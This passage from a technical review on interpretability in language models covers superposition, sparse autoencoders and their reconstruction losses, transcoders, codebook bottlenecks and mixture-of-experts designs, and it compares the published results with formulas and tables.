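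Elhage and colleagues had made a related argument in 2022, that models are limited by the amount of arithmetic they do rather than by their number of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each token, so it can have many more neurons for the same amount of arithmetic. If only active neurons required arithmetic, a model could split a polysemantic neuron into several monosemantic ones with almost no extra arithmetic. In their preliminary calculations, superposition was not the best arrangement under that condition.

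The proofs also assume that features are either on or off and that only a few are active at once. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the number of neurons grows by a factor of at least v · 2ᵛ when v features are active, which is about 21 million for 20 active features. A better construction may exist. But overlapping computations interfere more when more features are active, so a model with many active features may gain less from superposition and lose less from separation.

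There is some evidence that training can find such solutions. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the ordinary way. In this technique, the two inputs to a pair share a dedicated group of neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that even a wide layer with random weights makes every pair readable. This also makes it harder to estimate how wide an unmixed network would have to be, because researchers may detect features that the model never uses, and an unmixed network wouldn't need neurons for those.

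### Separate neurons at the same loss

Training can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 input dimensions, with about 8 features active at a time, and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. The networks all reached the same loss. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one neuron of their own, and another five had two.

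The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input is strong. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with every bias near −1 and let them drift slowly upwards. This produced mostly monosemantic neurons at every learning rate they tried, at about the same loss. In a version of the absolute-value task, the networks with more monosemantic neurons reached a lower loss.

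These results depended on having more neurons than features. Networks initialized with negative biases did slightly better than the others above 512 neurons, but slightly worse with 256 to 512. With 16 to 128 neurons there was no visible difference, although networks this small have too few neurons for each feature to have its own. The features also had to be sparse. Separation began to decline when about 16 features were active at once, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained when about 128 were active, twice the number of input dimensions.

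Wider layers also need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. Even their most separated networks kept about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, which made small corrections to all the outputs.

On these tasks, training can reach several solutions with the same loss, and the learning rate or starting point can determine which one it reaches. It is less clear whether this applies to language models. The toy network had two neurons for every feature. Adler and Shavit cite work that identified about 12 million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the researchers who did that work thought the true number was orders of magnitude higher. If language models have far more features than neurons, they don't meet the condition under which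 the toy network could separate its features without increasing the loss.

Jermyn and colleagues also separated the features only in the neurons. The 512 features still overlapped in the 64 input dimensions, as features may in a transformer's residual stream.

### Superposition and scaling laws

If superposition saves dimensions, it should also affect how quickly loss falls as models grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They used a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features that occurred at different frequencies. They controlled superposition through weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights a little at every step. With enough weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features, with little overlap. It represented all the features, with a lot of overlap, when they used a reversed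 version of the rule that pushed every feature's vector towards the same length.

Without overlap, the error comes from the features the network leaves out. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. The total frequency of the missing features, and therefore the error, then falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions. For α = 1.2, doubling the dimensions lowers the error by only 13 per cent, and halving the error takes 32 times as many dimensions.

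When features overlap strongly, the error comes from interference between them. If many directions share m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m, so doubling the number of dimensions halves the error. Liu and colleagues found this pattern for a wide range of frequency distributions, and at equal width the networks with more overlap had lower error. All four families of open language models they examined showed strong superposition, and their loss fell with width roughly as the toy model predicts.

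This suggests that forbidding overlap would reduce capability more as models get wider, but the evidence from language models is indirect. Liu and colleagues compared existing models and did not train versions without superposition, and their toy network has no transformer layers. They link the limit mainly to the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token probabilities, where more than 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions. A design that separates only the MLP's units does not change those matrices, so it would not necessarily lose capability in this way.

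### Interference inside a trained transformer

Overlapping features also create unwanted connections. If two features have similar directions in the residual stream, a component that reads one will also partly read the other, even if the two are unrelated. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to why it gave one particular answer.

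Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then looked for such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They approximated its MLP with a transcoder, a wide auxiliary network that predicts the MLP's output from its input using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They calculated the connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave 331 million "virtual weights", about 100 times the number of model parameters. The virtual weights are products of much smaller matrices, so training can't adjust each one independently.

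For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the model's predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. It is an estimate, in nats, of the difference between the model's predictions with and without the weight:

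effectiveness = ½ · average over tokens of Varₚ(a)

Here a lists the weight's changes to the scores of the possible next tokens, and Varₚ is the variance of those changes, with each token counted in proportion to its predicted probability p. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is large, but its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model override it.

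Most virtual weights had little effect. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing the least effective 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the helpful ones together lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it.

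The trained transformer therefore contains harmful interference, as the theory of superposition predicts, though its connections help far more than they hurt. Some of the harm may come from stopping training while the loss was still falling. The study did not train a model without interference, so it can't show how much better or worse such a model would perform.

Removing interference also didn't leave a small, readable network. Almost half of the sampled weights were helpful on average, though many had effects too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million weights, so an unmixed description in these units is nearly three times the size of the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that other units, such as tokens grouped by language or part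 of speech, would give a smaller description.

### Untested premises in large models

The capacity explanation depends mainly on how many useful features a language model has, how often each occurs and how much each lowers the loss. Nobody has measured these quantities for a large model. Elhage and colleagues suggested estimating them by training models of different sizes and measuring how the loss and the sparsity of their neurons change. They left open whether superposition would fade, stay constant or increase as models grow.

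The results on computation depend on further assumptions. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and note that many may take a range of values instead of being on or off. Language models may also compute far fewer features than the upper bound allows. A model that computed only twice as many features as it has neurons would need about twice the width to separate them, not a hundred times. Both explanations also assume that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, which is disputed.

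Larger experiments can help distinguish between these explanations. If separating features lowers capability because the model lacks room for them, a wider model should recover the lost performance, and the extra width needed should depend on how many features it has to keep apart. If training merely tends to settle on polysemantic neurons, a different starting point or training rule should separate the features at the same width and loss.

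## 2023 to 2026: sparse autoencoders added after training, and what they lose

If a trained language model represents more features than it has neurons, researchers can try to separate them in a larger network placed beside the model. Since 2023 that network has usually been a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE can have many times more units than the model has dimensions, so it has room to give each feature its own unit. But SAEs miss some of the information the model uses, and how much they miss is the main evidence from methods applied after training about how much capability is lost when features are separated.

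### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers choose a place in the model, often the residual stream partway through, and record the activation vector x there on millions or billions of tokens. The SAE learns to rebuild each vector from a few parts. Its units are called latents, which is a useful term because a latent may not match a feature the model uses.

The encoder gives every latent a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of x. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. Each latent also has a fixed direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as:

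z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here z lists the latents' activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the latents' activations.

To see the penalty's effect, suppose three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the model's activation is (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly with 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 units of the third. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favours the description with one latent. That description is correct only if the model itself uses few features at a time.

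The penalty also makes every activation too small. With λ = 0.4, the best activation for the third latent is 4.8 instead of 5. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. At the same sparsity, TopK SAEs rebuilt the language model's activations more accurately than the basic version. The team also had to prevent latents from becoming permanently inactive during training, which happened to up to 90 per cent of them without countermeasures.

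### Spliced loss and "loss recovered"

Training an SAE doesn't change the language model's weights. The SAE affects predictions only when its reconstruction x̂ replaces x as the input to the remaining layers. The resulting rise in loss shows how much useful information the SAE missed. A model with separated features would not have the same loss, because here the later layers learned to work with x and had no chance to adapt to x̂.

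Many papers convert spliced loss into a percentage called loss recovered. The comparison is with the loss when the activations at that place are all set to zero:

loss recovered = (zeroed loss − spliced loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 nats, zeroing the residual stream at one layer raises it to 10.0, and splicing in the SAE instead raises it to 2.2. The SAE has recovered 7.8 of the 8 nats, or 97.5 per cent, yet the loss is still 10 per cent higher than the original and the perplexity 22 per cent higher. The percentage recovered is high because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does far better.

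### Scaling to GPT-4

Gao and colleagues tested how far larger SAEs could close the gap. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and on smaller models of the same family, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through. For n latents with k active on each token, they fitted this formula to the error:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

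An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second does not depend on n, so it is a floor that no number of latents removes. The formula gives these values:

| Latents | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

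With 32 active latents, making the SAE 128 times wider lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30. Two-thirds of the remaining error is a floor that more width would not remove. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary of directions can compress. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error.

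Their largest SAE had 16 million latents. With its reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute, although the SAE scored 98.2 per cent on loss recovered. The two figures are easier to reconcile given that small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. If zeroing the layer raised the loss by 8 nats, as in the earlier example, the missing 1.8 per cent would be 0.14 nats.

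This compute multiplier of ten describes how much of GPT-4's ability depended on information that the SAE left out at one layer. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train. Explaining the whole model would require SAEs at many layers, and their errors could add up.

### The unexplained part

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector x − x̂. They used published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted the best linear map from the activation x to the error. The map predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15 to 72 per cent depending on the SAE. It would have predicted almost none if the error were random. Small and large SAEs also mostly rebuilt the same tokens badly.

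They called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, widening the SAE at a fixed number of active latents reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell a little. If the middle-layer trend continues, wider SAEs will never remove the nonlinear error in those layers.

The nonlinear error that forms the floor also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the spliced loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

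"Nonlinear" describes how the error relates to the activation, so nonlinear error does not prove that the model has nonlinear features. An SAE's own sparsity rule is nonlinear and could create such an error by activating the wrong latents. To check, Engels and colleagues kept the directions of trained SAEs and used a slower search to choose the active latents. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to describe. This suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features that lack a latent than linear error does, though the difference is small.

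### Training on the model's output

Some of the loss comes from the SAE's training objective. Squared error penalizes mistakes of the same size equally, whether they are in a direction that doesn't affect the model's output or in one that determines the next token. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead spliced the SAE into the model throughout training and trained it to keep the final token probabilities close to the original ones, with the model's own weights frozen.

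On GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with a loss of 3.139 nats on their test text, they compared three SAEs with similar loss increases:

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal sparsity, both new objectives avoided more than 55 per cent of the loss increase that ordinary SAEs caused in this model. Ordinary SAEs did not catch up when Braun and colleagues gave them twice the data or a dictionary two-thirds larger. Training with the new objectives took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

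However, an SAE trained only to match the output might produce the right token by sending the later layers a signal that the original model never uses. The activations in later layers did drift much further from the originals with this training. Adding a penalty for that drift reduced it to near the ordinary SAE's level with almost no increase in loss, which makes the third row of the table the most useful. Automated descriptions of the latents from this penalized SAE were at least as accurate as those for the ordinary SAE.

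### Replacing the MLP

Other researchers changed what the auxiliary network imitates. Transcoders predict an MLP's output from its input, so their latents describe a step of computation. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

With 32 active latents, an ordinary transcoder can write to the output in only 32 directions on any one token. A skip transcoder's matrix W_skip has no such limit and can compute the linear part of the MLP's function. Paulo and colleagues compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained to reconstruct the MLP's output, both with 32 active latents. Description scores are percentages, and guessing would score 50.

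| Model | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder | Description score, SAE | Description score, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.10% | 0.73% | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.49% | 0.43% | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50% | 1.00% | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.60% | 0.53% | 75.8% | 79.6% |

Skip transcoders did better on both measures in every model. For Gemma 2 2B, a power law with an illustrative exponent of 0.06 converts the loss increases into compute multipliers of about 1.30 for the SAE and 1.09 for the skip transcoder. These are much smaller than GPT-4's factor of ten, partly because an MLP's output is only one contribution to the residual stream and the rest passes through unchanged.

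The skip path accounts for much of the improvement in loss. On Pythia 160M, a transcoder without it had latents almost as easy to describe as the skip transcoder's, but it raised the loss by 1.23 per cent, more than the SAE did. The skip path is a residual channel that carries information past the readable latents. It is a linear map, which is easier to study than an MLP, but Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to future work.

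Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, went further in this direction with the Mixture of Decoders. An ordinary MLP computes a set of hidden neurons and then uses one matrix, its decoder, to turn them into an output. The new design keeps a dense set of hidden neurons of the original width but offers tens of thousands of decoders, of which a few are active on each token. For GPT-2 small, 21,490 separate decoders would need about 51 billion parameters. Oldfield and colleagues therefore gave all of them a common base matrix D, and each decoder only rescales the entries of D's output:

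output = (Cᵀa) ∗ (Dᵀz)

The vector z holds the dense hidden neurons, a specifies which decoders are active and how strongly, C contains each decoder's scaling factors, and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. The matrices C and D together have about 19 million parameters. Each decoder can still write in as many directions as the original decoder, so the output is no longer limited to k directions.

They trained these layers on GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and 1.4B, and Llama 3.2 3B, with about as many parameters as the transcoders used for comparison. The spliced loss was lower than with transcoders or skip transcoders at every sparsity tested, and it barely rose as they cut the number of active decoders. Reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller. On 34 probing and steering tasks, individual decoders did about as well as transcoder latents.

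The low loss is weaker evidence of disentanglement than it looks. If one decoder were always active and all its scaling factors were 1, the design could copy the original MLP exactly, polysemantic neurons included, without needing the other decoders. Oldfield and colleagues did find that their layers learned a shared decoder that performs a common base transformation, though they could train layers without one and get only slightly worse performance. In either case, much of the computation happens in the dense neurons in z, and the sparse part only adjusts the result. The probing and steering tests show that the active decoders track recognisable topics, but not that the layer's whole computation has become readable.

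The method in *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as ELUDe, has no loss. It splits a neuron into several subunits by dividing its incoming weights. It collects the inputs that activate the neuron most, groups them by which units in the previous layer caused the activation, and assigns each incoming weight to the group it serves. If a neuron responds to dogs through one set of connections and to violins through another, each set becomes a subunit. The subunits' values add up to the original neuron's value before its activation function, so the network's output cannot change.

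DUNE is a method for image models such as DINOv2. Bağcı and colleagues come closest to language with a steering demonstration in LLaVA-OneVision, which handles both images and text, so DUNE provides little evidence about the cost in language models. It also leaves a harder problem unaddressed. DUNE describes the original network in finer detail, but the network still computes with the polysemantic neuron, and the next layer still receives the sum, in which dogs and violins are mixed.

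### Do SAEs use the wrong units?

All these methods assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions, each representing one feature. If models represent some information in another form, an SAE will lose it, however well the features could be separated in principle. That loss would come from the SAE's assumption rather than from separating the features. The evidence differs for dense, nonlinear and hierarchical features.

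Many SAEs have dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. Researchers had suspected that these were accidents of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that they tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When the team removed the directions these latents cover and trained new SAEs on what was left, few new dense latents appeared. If dense latents were accidents of training, they should have come back. Each dense feature takes up one of the SAE's k active latents on most tokens. Engels and colleagues suggested handling dense features with a small dense channel beside the sparse latents, which would again be a residual channel.

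Part of the case for nonlinear features is that some quantities, such as dates, form a curve or circle inside a model. Suppose an SAE covers a circle with 12 evenly spaced latents and activates only the nearest one. A point halfway between two latents is 15 degrees from each, and about 7 per cent of its squared length goes unexplained. Adding latents reduces the error but splits one quantity into more pieces. If two latents can be active at once, however, four spaced 90 degrees apart can represent every point exactly. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reply similarly to the case for nonlinear features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*: ordinary features with correlated activations can produce a curve, and small sets of SAE latents did recover curves for dates and colours.

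Hierarchical features cause problems for SAEs when a general feature is always active together with a more specific one. For example, a model might have features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one latent available for them will learn roughly "pet". With two, it does best by learning "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires for pets in general. With three, it can learn all three features. A researcher who compared only the SAEs with one and two latents would conclude that larger SAEs destroy general features.

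Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words beginning with "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on 96 per cent of the "ab" words. With 2,048 latents, the best general latent fired on only 24 per cent of them, because a separate "ab" latent fired instead. With 131,072, a general latent fired on 95 per cent, alongside a specific one. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest one, so in this case the limit on active latents had been too strict and the units were recoverable.

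Nobody has determined how much each of these causes contributes to the spliced loss of a large SAE. The evidence for a real mismatch between SAEs and models is strongest for dense features, while hierarchy looks more like a budget problem. The nonlinear error that stays constant as SAEs widen still has no accepted explanation.

### Do SAEs find the model's features?

A low loss also would not prove that an SAE had found the right units. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own direction, but those directions would explain nothing. For similar reasons, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats polysemanticity as a third quantity to measure, alongside sparsity and reconstruction error.

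Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, one per feature, and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE each explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none.

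Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with partly random versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version fixed the latents' directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on automated description (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The team presents this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

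The criticism is strongest for sparse probing, where even fully fixed directions nearly matched trained ones. With 73,728 latents, some will track a given topic by chance. In reconstruction and causal editing, the close matches came from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than its name suggests. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to the direction's starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fully fixed directions, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the causal editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Learning the directions therefore matters, though much of the benefit shows up only weakly in the usual scores.

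Peng and colleagues tested instead whether separately trained SAEs find the same directions. They proved that if activations are sparse sums of fixed features, a nearly optimal SAE with the right sparsity recovers the most common features first, and a wider one also recovers rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature's frequency is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers on the order of 360 features for an SAE with 131,072 latents, ignoring constants, though the SAEs recovered far more in simulations.

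They then trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance.

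The soft-frozen SAEs should fail this test. If two of them start from unrelated random directions and turn as far as they can towards the same feature, their final directions have a cosine of only about 0.36. Agreement between separately trained SAEs is therefore better evidence of real structure than a good description score. That structure could still belong mostly to the text, with the model making little use of it.

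The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. In both, SAEs find common features first. Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs, the kind that did best in the artificial tests. Their theorem covers only SAEs whose reconstruction is close to the best possible. An SAE that has a latent for every feature but leaves 29 per cent of the variance unexplained is far from that, so the theorem does not apply to it. Training can also fail when reconstruction is good. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran 200 fits on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no fit recovered the full set of features, and the SAEs activated about ten times too many latents.

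The favourable evidence has a large gap for language models because Peng and colleagues' predictions have not been tested on residual streams, where most language-model SAEs operate. Peng and colleagues name this as the natural next test. Until someone runs it, an SAE's spliced loss could reflect missing features, wrong features or both.

### Readable latents and useful ones

Steering is an intervention test in which a researcher adds a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model writes, then checks whether the text moves towards the concept in the latent's description. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. They gave each SAE a description score and a steering score. The steering score combines how well the text expresses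 the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is.

SAEs with better descriptions were somewhat more likely to steer better. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, which means that the SAE with the higher description score also had the higher steering score in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents. It was slightly negative at 520 and 820 active latents, but with only 15 SAEs at each level, those values could easily be due to chance.

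Many latents hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues also selected those that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores were 53 per cent higher than with the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, clearer descriptions no longer predicted better steering, as the correlation between the two scores fell to about zero.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports a related gap for methods that look for known concepts. The features these methods found usually responded to only one concept, but steering a single feature often affected several concepts.

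## 2023 to mid-2025: sparse units trained into the model

When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no latent for some concept, either the SAE missed the concept or the language model never represented it as a separate feature. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, gave this ambiguity as a reason for building sparsity into the model itself. They also objected that SAEs trained from different random initializations can learn different features, and that the latents of SAEs trained on successive model checkpoints don't match, which makes it hard to track how a feature forms.

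Units trained into a model are part of its own computation, so unlike SAE features, they can't be artefacts of a second network, though researchers still have to test what they mean. The model also adapts to these units as it trains, so any extra loss is a real loss of capability, unlike the rise in loss from splicing in an SAE.

### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, took trained transformers, added a bottleneck to every layer and continued training. Each bottleneck has a codebook, usually a list of 10,000 learned vectors called codes. For every token, it compares the activation vector a with each code c by cosine similarity:

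sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (|a| |cᵢ|)

It then replaces a with the unweighted sum of the k most similar codes. Each code is either on or off, so there are no faint activations that could carry hidden information, which was the worry about softmax linear units. The bottleneck is very tight, since a choice of 8 codes from 10,000 carries at most 91 bits, whereas 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each hold 16,384 bits.

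Tamkin and colleagues first tested the method on sequences generated by a machine with 100 states, each of which leads at random to one of ten others. The sequences represented each state as two digits. With one active code per codebook, single codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neurons at the same recall. The codes also distinguished hundreds of combinations of a state and the digit after it, in layers with only 128 neurons.

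That codebook model had lost a lot of capability. The share of its generated transitions that the machine allows fell from 97 to 64 per cent, while its loss rose only from 1.179 to 1.269 nats. The rise looks small because most of the loss is unavoidable. With ten equally likely next states, even a perfect model would have a loss of about 1.15 nats per digit, and the codebook model was at least four times as far above that floor as the original. With 128 active codes, the share of valid transitions recovered to 96 per cent.

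For real text, they used a 410-million-parameter model from the Pythia series and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Loss (nats) | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410M | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Ordinary, 160M | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| Codebooks on attention, 8 codes | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Codebooks on attention, 64 codes | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Codebooks on MLPs, 100 codes | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| Codebooks on MLPs, 16 groups of 64 codes | 2.57 | 48.5% |

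The paper calls the loss of performance "modest". With 8 codes on attention, the 410-million-parameter model predicted text about as well as an ordinary model well under half its size, even though its MLPs were unconstrained. Constraining the MLPs instead raised the loss by 0.62 nats, an 86 per cent increase in perplexity. The grouped version did much better, but it is hardly sparse because it splits the MLP's output into 16 chunks of 64 dimensions and activates 64 codes for each.

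Codebooks seemed to reduce capability less on simple children's stories. A 21-million-parameter model with MLP codebooks reached a loss of 1.57, the same as the ordinary model after the same fine-tuning. The ordinary model had a loss of 1.82 before fine-tuning, so comparing against that figure would have made the codebooks seem to improve the model by 0.25 nats.

When Tamkin and colleagues froze the 410-million-parameter model and trained only its attention codebooks, next-token accuracy was 31 per cent. When they trained the model's weights too, it was 46 per cent. Much of the damage from adding a bottleneck after training therefore occurs because the model never learned to use it. The codebooks also slowed text generation, to about half the original speed with a fast search method and a third without it.

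The evidence that codes are easier to read than neurons is more mixed. Codes matched simple text patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with over 30 per cent higher average precision than the best neurons. But the comparison favours the codes, because the team first picked codes that seemed to follow simple patterns and then looked for neurons to match them. There is better evidence that the codes affect the output. In a steering test, switching on codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned it from 7.5 to 95 per cent.

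### Routing instead of dense neurons

In a mixture-of-experts model, the blocks of neurons that replace each MLP are called experts, and a router scores them for every token to decide which few to run. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, noticed that such a layer is equivalent to one wide, sparse MLP. If expert j has neuron activations z⁽ʲ⁾, output matrix W⁽ʲ⁾ and router weight ωⱼ, the layer's output is

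Σⱼ ωⱼ W⁽ʲ⁾z⁽ʲ⁾ = Wz

where W joins the experts' output matrices side by side and z stacks all their activations, each multiplied by its router weight. Unselected experts have a weight of zero, so most of z is zero.

They wanted wider MLPs because of results from small transformers they trained on records of chess games, where the true position of every piece is known. They measured how well single neurons tracked those positions. To compute the coverage score, they found the neuron that best detected each possible fact, such as a white knight on f3, and averaged the results. A perfect score is 1. An MLP with four times the usual number of neurons scored 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE on the standard model, at a similar total number of parameters.

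MoE-X has eight experts, of which two run on each token. Ordinary experts are still dense inside, so MoE-X makes two further changes. Each expert uses ReLU, which leaves many of its neurons at zero, and the router is more likely to select experts that will have few active neurons. To avoid running every expert to count them, the router estimates the fraction of an expert's neurons that will fire as Φ(μ/σ), where μ and σ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the neurons' inputs and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On chess, about 166 neurons were active per token. Replacing ReLU with the smoother GeLU raised that to 4,091.

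| Chess model | Loss | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| With softmax linear units | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Board reconstruction measures how much of the board one can recover from neurons that each detect some fact with at least 95 per cent precision. All the models used the same number of parameters per token. The ordinary mixture of experts scored nearly as well as MoE-X, so almost all the gain in coverage came from routing. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) similarly found that single-neuron classifiers often detected a concept almost as well as possible in mixture-of-experts language models but did poorly in dense ones.

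MoE-X had a head start in the chess comparison because its experts began with weights from a trained dense model. When Yang and colleagues trained the dense model for the same number of extra steps, its board reconstruction score rose to 0.674, slightly above the 0.657 of a MoE-X trained from scratch. The dense model's loss in the table was measured before this extra training, so MoE-X's tiny advantage in loss may come from the extra training rather than its design.

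On ordinary text, the paper reports that MoE-X had a lower perplexity than GPT-2, a dense model. The number of parameters in use was no longer equal:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 22.83 |
| GPT-2 Small with an SAE spliced in | 124M plus the SAE | 31.60 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, small | 180M | 18.36 |
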